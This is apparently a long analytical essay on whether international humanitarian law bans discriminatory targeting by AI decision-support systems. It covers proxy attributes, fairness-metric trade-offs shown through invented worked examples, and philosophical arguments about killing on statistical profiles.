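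Timmermans gives further arguments, some stronger than others. Canada's military manual treats non-discrimination as an operational principle, and the UN General Assembly called on Myanmar in 2006 and 2007 to stop military operations that targeted civilians in ethnic areas. But she concedes that such examples are rare. She also cites the preamble to Additional Protocol I, which gives weaker support because the adverse distinction it mentions concerns the origin of the conflict and the causes the parties espouse, not the race or religion of individuals.

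The legal scholar George Dvaladze makes the fullest case for the wider reading. His doctoral thesis, *Equality and non-discrimination in armed conflict* (2021), which preceded his book on the subject, treats discrimination as a problem in the conduct of hostilities as well as in the treatment of prisoners and civilians. In a published discussion of the book, also titled *Equality and non-discrimination in armed conflict* (2024), the human rights lawyer Mona Rishmawi endorses the book's conclusion about men and boys. An attacker who selects targets by prejudice, without verified information about their status, function or conduct, breaches the principles of distinction and precautions as well as the ban on adverse distinction.

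Alexander Breitegger, a senior legal adviser at the ICRC, considers Dvaladze's analysis the most elaborate to date but calls the ban's role in hostilities a matter of "ongoing examination". *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a report by Laura Bruun and Marta Bo of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), also finds the question open. In a shorter article, Bruun and Bo suggest that the ban could still guide states in applying the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions, especially when they use AI. The full report also argues that a state which rejects the wider reading must still try to prevent discriminatory effects, because it has a duty to take constant care to spare civilians.

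The narrow reading fits the structure of the treaties better, while the wider one fits the words of Rule 88 and the purpose of the ban. The practical objection is also getting weaker, because a decision-support system may hold records of language, birthplace and family for everyone it scores. But no court has settled the question, and a lawyer advising an armed force could not honestly present the wider reading as established law.

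### What the ban would add

Attackers may never aim at a civilian, so it is fair to ask why it matters if they choose one by race. In the 1980s the American legal scholar Peter Westen called equality an "empty idea" because it adds nothing once the law has settled what each person is owed. Dvaladze partly agrees, finding that detailed rules already cover most of the major humanitarian concerns in war, so victims seldom need a free-standing ban on discrimination. Vanessa Murphy, an ICRC legal adviser, replies in the 2024 discussion that such a ban still forbids more than all the other rules combined.

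The ban on adverse distinction would affect, for example, how certain an attacker must be that someone is a fighter. Suppose a decision-support system marks residents for attack when the probability that they are fighters reaches 80%, but uses a threshold of 60% for members of one ethnic minority. Both figures satisfy Norway's test of "more likely than not". If the probabilities are accurate and the system marks 1,000 people from each group exactly at its threshold, about 200 of the first group and 400 of the second will be civilians. The ban would forbid the lower threshold for the minority, whereas the duty of distinction sets no number and so does not clearly settle whether that threshold is lawful.

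It would also affect how an attacker counts bystanders. Timmermans cites the Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein, who argues that people intuitively give less weight to adult men than to women, children and the elderly, and that attackers should have some discretion to differentiate. In Dvaladze's view, leaving a group out of the proportionality assessment altogether because of a shared trait would be adverse distinction. For software that estimates civilian harm, someone has to decide whether a 30-year-old man counts as one civilian or less than one.

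Nelly Kamunde, a lawyer who took part in the discussion of Dvaladze's book, calls discrimination a "second-layer" violation. The first layer might be an attack on civilians' fields. The second is that the attacker chose those fields to punish one section of the population, as Dvaladze says Soviet forces did in Afghanistan in 1984. Investigators who overlook the second layer might record a hundred separate attacks without asking why all the victims came from the same community.

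Discrimination in a proportionality assessment is hard to prove. Breitegger points out that proving it requires comparing similar attacks in similar circumstances, including the military advantage each one offered. Outsiders rarely have that information. Targeting software could make part of the comparison easier, because an investigator with access to it could change only the recorded religion in a stored case and see whether the score changed. This test would reveal direct use of religion, but not the use of other data that indicate it.

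### Dvaladze's test

No treaty on armed conflict defines adverse distinction. Dvaladze adapts a test from human rights law to war. Under this test, a distinction is unlawful if it meets four conditions.

1. **Unfavourable treatment.** The person fares worse than someone else. A neutral rule can also meet this condition if its effects fall more heavily on one group.
2. **A comparable situation.** The other person is in a relevantly similar position. In war this usually means comparing people within one legal category, such as one civilian with another.
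3. **A prohibited ground.** The difference rests on a trait such as race, sex or religion.
4. **No objective and reasonable justification.** Dvaladze rules out administrative convenience, long-standing tradition and common stereotypes as justifications.

Intent is not one of the conditions, so a developer who never meant to disadvantage anyone can still build a system that discriminates.

Direct use of a trait in a target profile nearly always meets the first three conditions, so most cases depend on the fourth. SIPRI reports that some experts at its 2025 workshop thought the law of armed conflict left parties broad discretion in designing target profiles. It also quotes Article 36's observation that no rule explicitly bars using identity markers to identify combatants in wars between states. Bruun and Bo conclude that a criterion falls outside that discretion if it is unreasonable and produces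 foreseeable, systematic errors.

### Applying the test

The strongest case for using religion is an armed group that recruits from a single sect. In a hypothetical province of 200,000 adults, 50,000 belong to the sect. The group has 1,000 fighters, 950 of them from the sect. One pattern of phone use appears in 90% of fighters and 1% of civilians.

| | Sect members | Everyone else | Whole province |
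|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 50,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 |
| Fighters | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Fighters with the phone pattern | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Civilians with the phone pattern | About 490 | About 1,500 | About 1,990 |
| Share of matches who are fighters | 64% | 3% | 31% |

The arithmetic would support a commander who argued that the 64% is accurate and that ignoring religion would throw away real information. But using religion would mean treating two men with identical phone records very differently, one as a probable fighter and the other as an almost certain civilian, only because of how other members of the first man's sect behave. That is hard to reconcile with the courts' demand for evidence about the particular target.

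A better rule is that the evidence must justify an attack without counting religion. In this province the phone pattern alone would not be enough, since only 31% of the people who match it are fighters. If analysts found a second, independent sign with the same error rates, about 98% of the people who showed both would be fighters, and the case would not need religion. Commanders may still study how the group recruits, but belonging to the sect should not be the deciding factor in attacking anyone.

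This danger also arises in conflicts without such software. Timmermans reports that Nuer civilians in South Sudan became especially vulnerable because others saw them as supporters of the armed opposition. That perception mixed ethnicity with political opinion, which is also a protected trait and perhaps the one most likely to end up in a profile of an armed group. Members tend to share the group's politics, so a model trained on their messages may learn to recognise slogans. But many civilians repeat the same slogans, and neither the ICRC nor the US Department of Defense treats sympathy with a group as membership in it.

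Sex needs more care, because many armies consist almost entirely of men. An attack on such an army does not discriminate against men, since the attacker aims at soldiers and could lawfully attack a woman in the same unit too. But when being male helps to select the target, Timmermans calls this both direct discrimination and a breach of the presumption of civilian status. Conscription does not justify the practice. Even if a state has called up half its men aged 18 to 45, most of those men are in barracks or at the front, so the men shopping in a city are disproportionately those it exempted, rejected or has not yet called.

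Using sex to spare people raises a different problem, which is unfairness to civilian men. Officers reportedly checked that Lavender's targets had a male voice. Calling off an attack on a woman is defensible there because Hamas's military wing has no women, which is an objective reason, and because the check prevents a mistake. But if it is the only check, civilian men get no effective verification. The attacker could remedy that by adding checks that work for them too.

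Age can be easier to justify as an attribute than religion, at least at the extremes. A toddler cannot command a rocket unit, so ruling one out does not rely on a stereotype. The law also gives children special protection, so a profile that excludes anyone who appears to be under 15 from attack makes a favourable distinction, which the ban permits. But being a child does not always rule out an attack. A 14-year-old firing at troops is taking a direct part in hostilities, even though the people who recruited him acted unlawfully. An autonomous weapon would have to distinguish that boy from one with a toy gun, and an age estimate would not help. Between the extremes, age is such weak evidence of whether someone is a fighter that being 25 instead of 55 is no objective reason for attack.

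Enemy nationality can justify some differences in treatment. In a war between states, a government may intern enemy nationals on its territory if its security makes this absolutely necessary, but it may not shoot them for their nationality. Most enemy nationals are civilians, and some of the enemy's soldiers may be foreign volunteers, so a passport database would include people the attacker must spare and miss people it may attack. A uniform or a unit's radio traffic is better evidence because it indicates membership in the armed forces.

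Dialect is the most difficult case. Suppose infiltrators in civilian clothes cross a border and speak with the accent of the region they came from. Software at a checkpoint flags the accent, and soldiers question the speaker. Language is a protected ground under Article 75, but this use of accent may meet the fourth condition if the threat is real, the questioning is brief, and soldiers stop using the accent once it no longer helps. The accent could not justify opening fire. If 5,000 refugees from the region have passed through the town along with 10 infiltrators, 99.8% of the people with that accent are refugees. A decision-support system might therefore use dialect to prompt questioning, but an autonomous weapon's target profile should leave it out because the weapon cannot question anyone.

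### Human rights law

If the ban on adverse distinction does not cover attacks, human rights law still gives some protection, because it continues to apply during armed conflict and forbids arbitrary killing. The International Court of Justice held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the law of armed conflict determines which killings in hostilities are arbitrary. The ICRC's *Islamic law and the right to life in armed conflict* (2026) likewise says that the rules on hostilities must inform what counts as arbitrary. So human rights law does not normally protect a soldier from attack in battle, but it protects a civilian whom an attacker singles out by ethnicity.

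Rishmawi notes that the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, interprets "arbitrary" to mean not only "against the law" but also unjust or unpredictable. On this view, the lower threshold for an ethnic minority could make a killing arbitrary even if the evidence met a national standard. A government that accepted only the Court's formula would answer that the law of armed conflict decides whether the killing is arbitrary, which leads back to the dispute over adverse distinction.

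A human rights treaty allows states to suspend some rights during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. According to the study chapter in the Special Court for Sierra Leone filing, the treaty forbids emergency measures that discriminate solely on grounds of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin. That list omits political opinion and national origin, but the study argues that both remain protected in war because the Additional Protocols include them.

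The convention on racial discrimination covers distinctions based on race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin, and it applies to their effects as well as their purpose. It does not cover sex or religion as such. In 2021 the International Court of Justice held that "national origin" does not include current nationality, so singling people out by passport alone would probably fall outside the convention.

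These treaties also have limits that the law of armed conflict lacks. The study records a majority view that human rights law binds governments but not armed groups. Whether the treaties cover attacks abroad is also disputed. In *Banković* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that victims of a NATO air strike on Belgrade were outside the attacking states' jurisdiction because those states did not control the territory. The UN Human Rights Committee, by contrast, holds that a state must respect the right to life of anyone its military operations directly and foreseeably affect.

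The terms used in AI policy can obscure these duties. HCSS (2025), a research centre in The Hague, warns that terms such as "bias mitigation" may not match the standards in human rights law and the law of armed conflict. This concern is sound because "mitigation" suggests that reducing a disparity is enough. A state that deliberately gave people higher scores because of their race would still be breaking the law if it halved the increase.

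### Persecution and genocide

The gravest discriminatory attacks are international crimes. Persecution, a crime against humanity, means severely depriving people of fundamental rights because of the group they belong to, as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. The statute of the International Criminal Court lists political, racial, national, ethnic, cultural, religious and gender grounds. Genocide covers only crimes against national, ethnic, racial and religious groups, and the perpetrator must intend to destroy the group, in whole or in part.

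A commander can commit genocide and still claim to have distinguished fighters from civilians, as happened at Srebrenica. Timmermans recounts that the Bosnian Serb general Ratko Mladić said he had respected civilian immunity by freeing women, children and the elderly. His forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys, most of them prisoners, and the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted him of genocide. They had singled out the group by ethnicity and religion, then used sex and age to choose whom to kill within it.

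EJIL: Talk!'s *Key Common Provisions and Protection of Civilians in the 2025 Commentary* reports that the ICRC's new commentary on the Fourth Geneva Convention treats the law of armed conflict, human rights law and criminal law as complementary. But a state can breach a ban on discrimination without meaning to, while persecution and genocide require proof that a person acted with discriminatory intent.

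Prosecutors would have to look for discriminatory intent among the people who chose the attributes, approved the system or ordered the strikes. An engineer who didn't know that a model had learned to recognise an ethnic group would lack that intent. A commander who knew that the system kept marking that group's civilians as targets, and went on approving the strikes, would have a much weaker defence. His knowledge alone would not prove persecution, but a court could weigh it with his orders and statements. He could also be guilty of the war crime of attacking civilians, which requires no discriminatory intent, if prosecutors proved he knew he was targeting civilians.

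## Neutral attributes that stand in for protected traits

A targeting system can mark one ethnic group far more often than others without any record of ethnicity. Its inputs may be phone contracts, travel times and the streets where people sleep. None of these is a protected trait, but each can be a proxy for one, meaning that it carries information about that trait. If these inputs differ between groups, the system's errors can differ too.

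An attribute is a proxy for a trait in a given population if knowing the attribute changes the probability that a person has the trait. If 10% of a city's residents belong to a minority but 40% of the people who use a certain market do, then using the market is a proxy for belonging to the minority. The same attribute may not be a proxy in another city. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, gives the example of the language people speak at home, which is a much better guide to whether they are immigrants if an observer also knows which country they live in.

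*Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) uses a stricter definition, in which a perfect proxy must predict the protected trait and be predictable from it. A postcode would not qualify, because it may reveal ethnicity but can't be predicted from it. The one-way definition is more useful for targeting, because the danger to a civilian is that software can infer ethnicity from a postcode.

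Under the one-way definition, nearly every attribute is a proxy for something, and Tschantz warns that auditors could go "proxy fishing". He therefore separates whether an attribute can predict a trait from whether the system's output depends on that attribute. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, add a third element by defining proxy discrimination as a neutral practice that falls more heavily on a protected group and is useful to its adopter at least partly because it does.

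They illustrate this with a life insurer whose software charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to get genetic tests for cancer risk. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers. If the insurer already knew everyone's genes, membership would probably add nothing, so it stands in for genetic risk. Membership would probably predict claims just as well if the insurer knew everyone's race, so on this definition it does not stand in for race, even though most of the people who pay more are African American.

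### Why deleting the trait does not remove it

Several weak proxies can add up to a strong one. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of a city, and four habits are each three times as common among its members as among others: phoning a particular valley, switching the phone off on a particular weekday, riding one bus line, and buying phone credit from one chain of shops. Someone with one of these habits has a 25% chance of belonging to the minority. With two habits the chance is 50%, with three it is 75%, and with all four it is 90%, provided the habits are independent within each group. Even if a developer deleted ethnicity from the data and approved each habit as harmless, the software could still infer many people's ethnicity. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) calls this "redundant encodings", a term from legal scholars Barocas and Selbst.

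Phone records can reveal a person's sex even when sex is left out of the data. Al-Zuabi, Jafar and Aljoumaa (2019), in *Predicting customer's gender and age depending on mobile phone data*, studied about 18,000 customers of the Syrian operator SyriaTel whose sex and age they knew. They removed both from the inputs and kept 220 features, such as the length of calls by day and night, the number of contacts, how widely a phone moved between antennas, and which news services the customer took. Their best model predicted sex correctly for 85.6% of people. Guessing "male" every time would have been right for 64%, so using the features eliminated about three fifths of the errors. SKYNET used much the same kinds of data.

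The Syrian result shows that a model can reconstruct sex when trained to do so, but not that a targeting model will. A model trained to find fighters will reconstruct sex or ethnicity only as far as that helps it match its labels, though it often will help. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) points out that if the thing a model predicts is associated with a protected trait, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the association. When an armed group recruits mainly from one sect, a model that ranks people by resemblance to the group's fighters will tend to rank the sect's civilians highly too.

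Removing the obvious proxies can make discrimination harder to detect. Prince and Schwarcz argue that software without access to a predictive trait, or to its best-known substitutes, will find less intuitive ones. A lawyer reviewing a decision-support system would notice "home village" on a list of inputs, but probably not a combination of antenna changes and call lengths that stands in for the same trait.

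### Skewed attributes, labels and surveillance

An attribute can produce a skewed list even when the data are accurate and every label is right. A phone company may correctly record who has a prepaid contract, for example, but poorer people and foreigners may have no other kind. The same problem arises with objects. Experts at a SIPRI workshop considered loitering munitions that would find weapons stores and temporary command centres by their shape, layout and building materials. They warned that the munitions would misidentify targets if developers ignored regional building styles, and that software could mistake local religious practice around a building for enemy activity.

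Skew in the labels is a different problem, because the software then learns wrong answers. Tschantz notes that a parole board wants to know who will reoffend, but its records only show who was convicted again. Similarly, armies want to know who fights, but their files record whom they detained, killed or put on a list. Suppose analysts have wrongly labelled 3% of a minority's civilians as fighters, and 0.5% of other civilians. A model that copies the labels perfectly will wrongly mark the minority's civilians as fighters at six times the rate of other civilians. As with the reported American rule for counting the dead, a test against the same labels would not reveal these errors.

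Uneven surveillance can skew the data even when all the labels are correct. Suppose two valleys each have 10,000 residents, 100 of them fighters. The army watches the northern valley, where a minority lives, four times as closely, and identifies 40 fighters there and 10 in the south. The records suggest that northerners are four times as likely to be fighters, although the true rates are equal. If commanders divide next year's drones and intercepts in proportion to the recorded numbers, the north will get four fifths of them again, and the next records will seem to confirm the first. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) describes the same problem with data on terrorist cells. The data may accurately reflect where an army has struck but still mislead, because the army struck where it had been looking. Blanchard and Bruun warn of cycles of suspicion in which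 a group's place in old data justifies watching it more.

Developers can fix a bad attribute by dropping or replacing it, and wrong labels by having people recheck them against the legal test for membership. Rechecking would not help with the two valleys, where all 50 labels are correct. The army would have to look equally hard in both places, or at least estimate how many fighters it was missing in the south.

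### Civilians taken for threats

Bruun and Bo write that bias can lead to harm when a system mistakes civilians for threats or fails to detect them.

A neutral attribute can stand in for a protected trait when, for example, a system treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of an enemy fighter in a place where migrant workers commonly use them. The following figures are invented to illustrate the size of the effect.

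| Group | People | Share using prepaid phones | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian residents | 90,000 | 5% | 4,500 |
| Civilian migrant workers | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
| Fighters | 100 | 80% | 80 |

The attribute marks 10,580 people, of whom fewer than 1% are fighters. Migrants are a tenth of the civilians but 57% of those wrongly marked, which makes a migrant twelve times as likely as a resident to be wrongly marked. Migrant workers usually differ from residents in national origin, which is on the treaty lists of protected traits, although being a migrant worker is not.

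A developer might still want to keep the attribute, because fighters use prepaid phones nearly eight times as often as civilians do, which is a strong signal by the standards of such data. The developer would expect other attributes to remove the civilians it wrongly flags, but they may not do so if they also reflect migrant life. Suppose the system also requires that a person shares a room with several other young men. Assume this is true of 5% of residents, 60% of migrants and 80% of fighters, the same shares as for prepaid phones, and is independent of phone type within each group. The list shrinks to 225 residents, 3,600 migrants and 64 fighters. Precision doubles to 1.6%, but migrants now make up 94% of the civilians on the list.

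If a decision-support system produces the list, an officer who knows the city may realise what the people on it have in common, but may not if the system shows the officer one name at a time.

Surrender has no agreed form, so a system that recognises it by one gesture can leave soldiers from some cultures unprotected when they surrender. SIPRI's workshop discussed a loitering munition trained to hold fire when it detected arms raised above the head. Such a munition could miss the gestures that other cultures use. Examples of surrender are also rare in the data, so developers would have few examples of those other gestures to train it on.

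### Civilians the system does not detect

The second route mainly affects proportionality, because attackers cannot count bystanders they have not detected. Bruun and Bo give the example of a decision-support system that misses people in wheelchairs because few or none appeared in its training data.

Civilian traffic research offers some evidence that this could happen. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, report that the standard driving datasets label people simply as pedestrians, without recording who uses a wheelchair, walker or cane. A detector trained on these datasets might still recognise a wheelchair user as a person, but testers could not use the labels to measure how often it failed to. Liu and colleagues knew of no public dataset that showed people with a range of mobility aids outdoors in real conditions, so they made one in a Montreal car park. The people in it are graduate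 students playing the role of mobility aid users, so it is unclear how well the dataset represents people who use the aids every day.

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four datasets and found a miss rate 20.14% higher for children than for adults. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 detector-dataset combinations. On average, the detectors did about equally well on men and women, and on people with light and dark skin, which is where public debate about bias would have suggested looking for a gap. Cameras on cars film people from a different angle than drones do, so the figure can't be assumed to apply to a weapon.

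SIPRI warns that a system that uses phone activity as a sign of civilian presence may overlook people with little access to phones. Israel has used phone data for this purpose in Gaza. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a tool that tracked mobile phones to monitor the evacuation of parts of northern Gaza. The NZ Herald, citing two people, reports that software estimated the number of civilians in an area from drone footage and smartphones connecting to cell towers.

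*Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* (+972 Magazine, 2025) cites two intelligence sources who said the army used phone activity over a wide area to class whole neighbourhoods as "green", meaning that no more than 20% of residents remained. They said it then scaled down the expected deaths in each house to match, so a house where ten people had lived would count as holding two. One source said that a part of Khan Younis marked green was clearly still inhabited. The army had not responded when the article was published.

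If this account is right, the method would fail even with a perfect estimate for the area, because families tend to leave or stay together. Suppose 100 houses each held a family of ten, and 80 families have left. The average is now two people per house, but an attack on a man at home would hit one of the 20 full houses and put about ten people at risk. The people who stay also differ from those who leave. Muhammad Shehada, a Palestinian analyst, told +972 Magazine that those unable to leave included elderly people, people with disabilities, pregnant women and orphans. Some of them may be the least likely to be using a phone. According to SIPRI, people with disabilities can make up as much as 30% of the population during a conflict, so prewar data will undercount them.

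A targeting system with a low false-positive rate could still contribute to unlawful attacks if it correctly identified every fighter in a town but wrongly reported that no civilians were with them.

### Why two measures of fairness conflict

Comparing either false-positive rates or precision across groups is a reasonable way to check whether a system treats groups equally when it marks people. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when base rates differ, a system with equal precision in both groups cannot also have both equal false-positive rates and equal rates of missed detections.

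The reason is arithmetic. Let *p* be the base rate. In a population of *N* people there are *pN* fighters and (1 − *p*)*N* civilians. The number of fighters marked is the detection rate times *pN*, and the number of civilians marked is the false-positive rate times (1 − *p*)*N*. Precision fixes the ratio between those two numbers. At 90% precision, for instance, there is one civilian for every nine fighters. Rearranging gives

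false-positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × detection rate.

If precision and detection are the same in two groups, only the first term differs, and it depends entirely on the share of fighters in each group. For example, two groups of 100,000 people with base rates of 1% and 0.1% contain 1,000 and 100 fighters, respectively.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 1,000 | 100 |
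| Fighters marked (80%) | 800 | 80 |
| Civilians marked | 89 | 9 |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 0.09% | 0.009% |

Civilians in group A are ten times as likely as civilians in group B to be wrongly marked as targets, even though a mark is equally likely to be correct in both groups.

The dispute that prompted Chouldechova's paper had the same structure. Journalists found that COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending, wrongly rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its maker replied, also correctly, that a high score was equally reliable for both groups. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equally reliable high scores made some gap in error rates unavoidable.

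A commander deciding whether to attack someone on the list needs to know its precision, which bears on how likely that person is to be a fighter. If precision is lower for one group, the army is accepting weaker evidence for killing that group's members. Civilians care more about the false-positive rate, which is their risk of being listed despite having done nothing. They also have reason to care how many names are on the list. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a false-positive rate falls if more low-risk people are included in the calculation. In the prepaid-phone example, the overall false-positive rate for civilians is 10.5%. Adding 100,000 villagers without phones would halve that rate but leave the same 10,500 civilians on the list.

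Forcing the false-positive rates to match would be a mistake. Raising group B's rate to 0.09% would put about 90 of its civilians on the list, ten times as many as before. Even if the system then found every fighter in group B, precision there would be only 53%, and nobody in group A would be any safer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a worked example of the same approach, in which lowering one group's threshold equalises the two rates by nearly tripling that group's rate, from 9.3% to 26.9%. Lowering group A's rate to match B's instead, with precision still at 90%, would mean finding only 8% of the fighters in group A, where most of the fighters are.

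Precision should therefore come first, with a minimum that the system must meet separately in each group. Developers should then find better evidence to reduce the false-positive rate in the worst-affected group. If they cut group A's rate to 0.009% and still found 800 fighters, precision there would rise to about 99%, which would help both the civilians and the commander.

Different base rates explain only some disparities. Suppose that 90 of the 100 fighters in the phone example are residents and 10 are migrants, so that the base rate is about 0.1% in both groups, and that 80% of the fighters in each group use prepaid phones. The false-positive rate is then 60% for migrants and 5% for residents, and precision is 0.13% for migrants and 1.6% for residents. Since the base rates are equal, the attribute causes these disparities. If an army claims that base rates do differ, someone needs to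 check whether closer surveillance of one group produced the difference, as in the two valleys.

### When a proxy is acceptable

Banning every attribute that correlates with a protected trait would rule out military uniforms, which correlate with sex because most soldiers in most armies are men. It would also often reduce accuracy, as Barocas and Selbst warn, because the same data can carry both relevant information and group membership. A workable criterion would allow an attribute only if it tracks the person's own military role or act and still helps tell targets from civilians among people who share the protected trait.

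An attribute's correlation with a protected trait is, by itself, a poor objection to using it. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant, which correlates with race. Its use in predicting sickle-cell anaemia has little to do with race, because the gene is so closely tied to the disease. Similarly, the uniform of an army that recruits from one ethnic group correlates with ethnicity, but it still separates soldiers from civilians within that group.

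| Attribute | Tracks a military role or act? | Keeps its value within the group? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform of an army drawn from one ethnic group | Yes | Yes, since the group's civilians seldom wear it | Acceptable |
| Giving fire orders on an armed group's radio network | Yes | Yes | Acceptable |
| Prepaid phone | No | Barely, among migrant workers | Unacceptable |
| Worship at a mosque where an armed group recruits | No | Perhaps | Unacceptable |
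| Walking on after an order to stop | Sometimes | No, among deaf people | Unacceptable unless someone can check |

The mosque example shows why the criterion needs its first part. Among Muslims in the city, those who attend that mosque might be more likely to be fighters than those who attend another. The attribute would then pass a purely statistical test, but using it would still single people out for where they pray. Calling an attribute "acceptable" means only that it may count as evidence.

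The second part is close to Prince and Schwarcz's question about whether an attribute still predicts once the trait is known, but targeting requires a separate answer for each group. Among residents, fighters are 16 times as likely as civilians to use a prepaid phone. Among migrants, they are only 1.3 times as likely. A statistical model that controlled for migrant status and reported one average effect could make the attribute look informative for everyone, when it is nearly worthless for migrants, the group it marks most often.

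The system's final score has to pass the same test, which is whether a high score still separates fighters from civilians among members of the minority. Testing each attribute separately is not enough. The four habits that together revealed the minority with 90% probability were each weak indicators on their own, so a reviewer who tested them one at a time might have approved them all.

There may be too few known fighters in a small group to measure this well. If 8 of 10 known migrant fighters used prepaid phones, the true share could be from about 44% to 97%. Since 60% of civilian migrants use them, migrant fighters could be between 0.7 and 1.6 times as likely as civilian migrants to use one. Even the top of that range is weak evidence. Where the range is too wide to tell whether an attribute helps identify fighters, the presumption of civilian status is a good reason to leave it out.

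Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, proposes a different criterion for American law, which he says has no clear test for proxies. A decision tool would pass if it had the weakest total proxy power among comparable tools. This criterion could help an army choose between two systems that are both good enough. It is too lenient as a first test for targeting because it compares tools only with each other, so the least discriminatory of three bad systems would pass.

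Applying the two-part criterion requires personal data, since testers can't check how an attribute performs among migrants or deaf people without knowing who belongs to those groups. Bruun and Bo warn that more representative data may require more surveillance of the local population and intrude further on its privacy. An army could also select targets from a file that lists residents by ethnicity and disability. Testers can limit this danger by collecting these details from a consenting sample and keeping them out of the operational system, though few people in a war zone may feel free to refuse.

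## The ethics of killing on the basis of a profile

Under the law of armed conflict, an army may attack an enemy conscript who is asleep in barracks, hates the war and has never fired a shot. Many people would hesitate to say he has lost his right to life. An attribute the law allows can still be morally doubtful, either because it picks out people who have done nothing to lose that right or because it is the wrong kind of evidence to kill on.

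### What makes a person liable to be killed

Philosophers call a person liable to be killed if killing them would not violate their rights. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer tied liability in war to status. As *The Traditional Theory of the Just War* explains, he held that soldiers on both sides have "an equal right to kill" each other, even if one side has no good reason for fighting, and that they do wrong only by breaking the rules of combat. The central rule forbids targeting civilians, who keep their immunity because they threaten nobody. This view is close to the law and allows a targeting system to use much the same attributes. The system could use signs that someone belongs to a fighting force, such as a uniform or a post in a unit, but not the person's opinions or reasons for enlisting.

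Jeff McMahan, Walzer's best-known critic, objects that posing a threat does not by itself make someone liable to attack. A woman who fights off a murderer threatens him, but that gives him no right to attack her. McMahan's proposed criterion is "moral responsibility for an unjust threat" (quoted in E-International Relations). Under this criterion, an invader responsible for taking part would be liable, but a soldier repelling the invasion would not. According to *The Morality and Law of War*, theories of this kind combine responsibility, contribution to a threat, and the unjustified harm threatened, but their supporters disagree about how much of each is necessary.

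On McMahan's view, almost nothing a sensor records would settle whether someone is liable to be killed. A uniform shows which army someone belongs to, but not whether the wearer volunteered, knew the war was unjust, or faced prison for refusing. The view could also allow targeting systems to use attributes that the law excludes. A newspaper owner who campaigned for the invasion may be more responsible for it than a 19-year-old conscript, so software built to score responsibility would need speeches, donations and voting records. A low threshold for responsibility would list millions of taxpayers as targets, while a high one would leave out much of the invading army.

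Most of Walzer's critics still accept civilian immunity in practice, which lets them avoid the first result. Lazar (2017), in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, says that these critics have radically undermined Walzer's defence of his principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes many other philosophers who keep his conclusions but look for better arguments for them.

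McMahan's view seems more convincing about individuals, but no army can find out during a battle why each enemy soldier enlisted. A targeting system should therefore use evidence of responsibility only to spare people, and never to target a civilian for political responsibility. If intelligence shows that a unit consists of forced recruits who would surrender if they could, the attacker has a moral reason to give them the chance.

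### The prison yard

In a well-known puzzle in the philosophy of law, 100 prisoners are exercising in a yard. Ninety-nine of them attack a guard, and no evidence shows which one took no part. A prosecutor charges one prisoner at random. The probability that he took part is 99%, but most people think it would be wrong to convict him on that figure alone. This suggests an argument against killing on the basis of a profile.

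1. The probability that the chosen prisoner took part is 99%.
2. It would still be wrong to punish him on that figure alone.
3. It would be wrong because of the kind of evidence, since 999 prisoners out of 1,000 would be no better.
4. Killing someone requires evidence of at least as good a kind as punishing them does.
5. A match with a target profile is the same kind of evidence as the headcount in the yard.

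If all five premises are true, nobody may kill a person because of a profile alone, however accurate it is.

The second premise is plausible for punishment but does not hold throughout the law. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025) points out that courts accept purely statistical evidence in some lawsuits over harm from toxic substances. Those cases decide who pays compensation, though, and courts are most reluctant to rely on such evidence when they would be punishing someone.

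Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suggests what the headcount lacks. In her main example, a taxi weaving across the road at night forces Mrs Smith into a parked car. She could not see the taxi's colour, but Red Cab operated six of every ten cabs in town that night. The taxi was therefore 60% likely to be Red Cab's, which should satisfy the civil standard of "more probable than not", yet most people are uneasy about making the company pay. They would be less uneasy if a witness said that the cab looked red, even though witnesses make mistakes.

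Thomson's explanation is causal. If the cab was red, that would explain why it looked red to the witness, whereas Red Cab's share of the town's cabs has no such connection with the accident. She calls evidence that has the right causal connection "individualized". It need not be more reliable than a statistic, and it can be numerical. A firm's hiring figures, for example, may point to a policy of discrimination that also explains why the firm rejected a particular applicant. A jury without individualised evidence may have good reason to believe its verdict, but the verdict would be true only by luck.

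Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, explain the same intuition in terms of sensitivity. Someone's belief is sensitive if they would probably not have held it had it been false. Suppose 1,000 people attend a stadium event and only ten bought tickets. A court that convicts John of gatecrashing on those numbers would have convicted him even if he had been one of the ten. If the court relies on a video of him climbing the fence, its belief is sensitive, because there would probably be no such video if he had not climbed it. The legal scholar Michael Pardo prefers a related property, safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. Enoch and Spectre (2019), in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, doubt that safety has the value he gives it.

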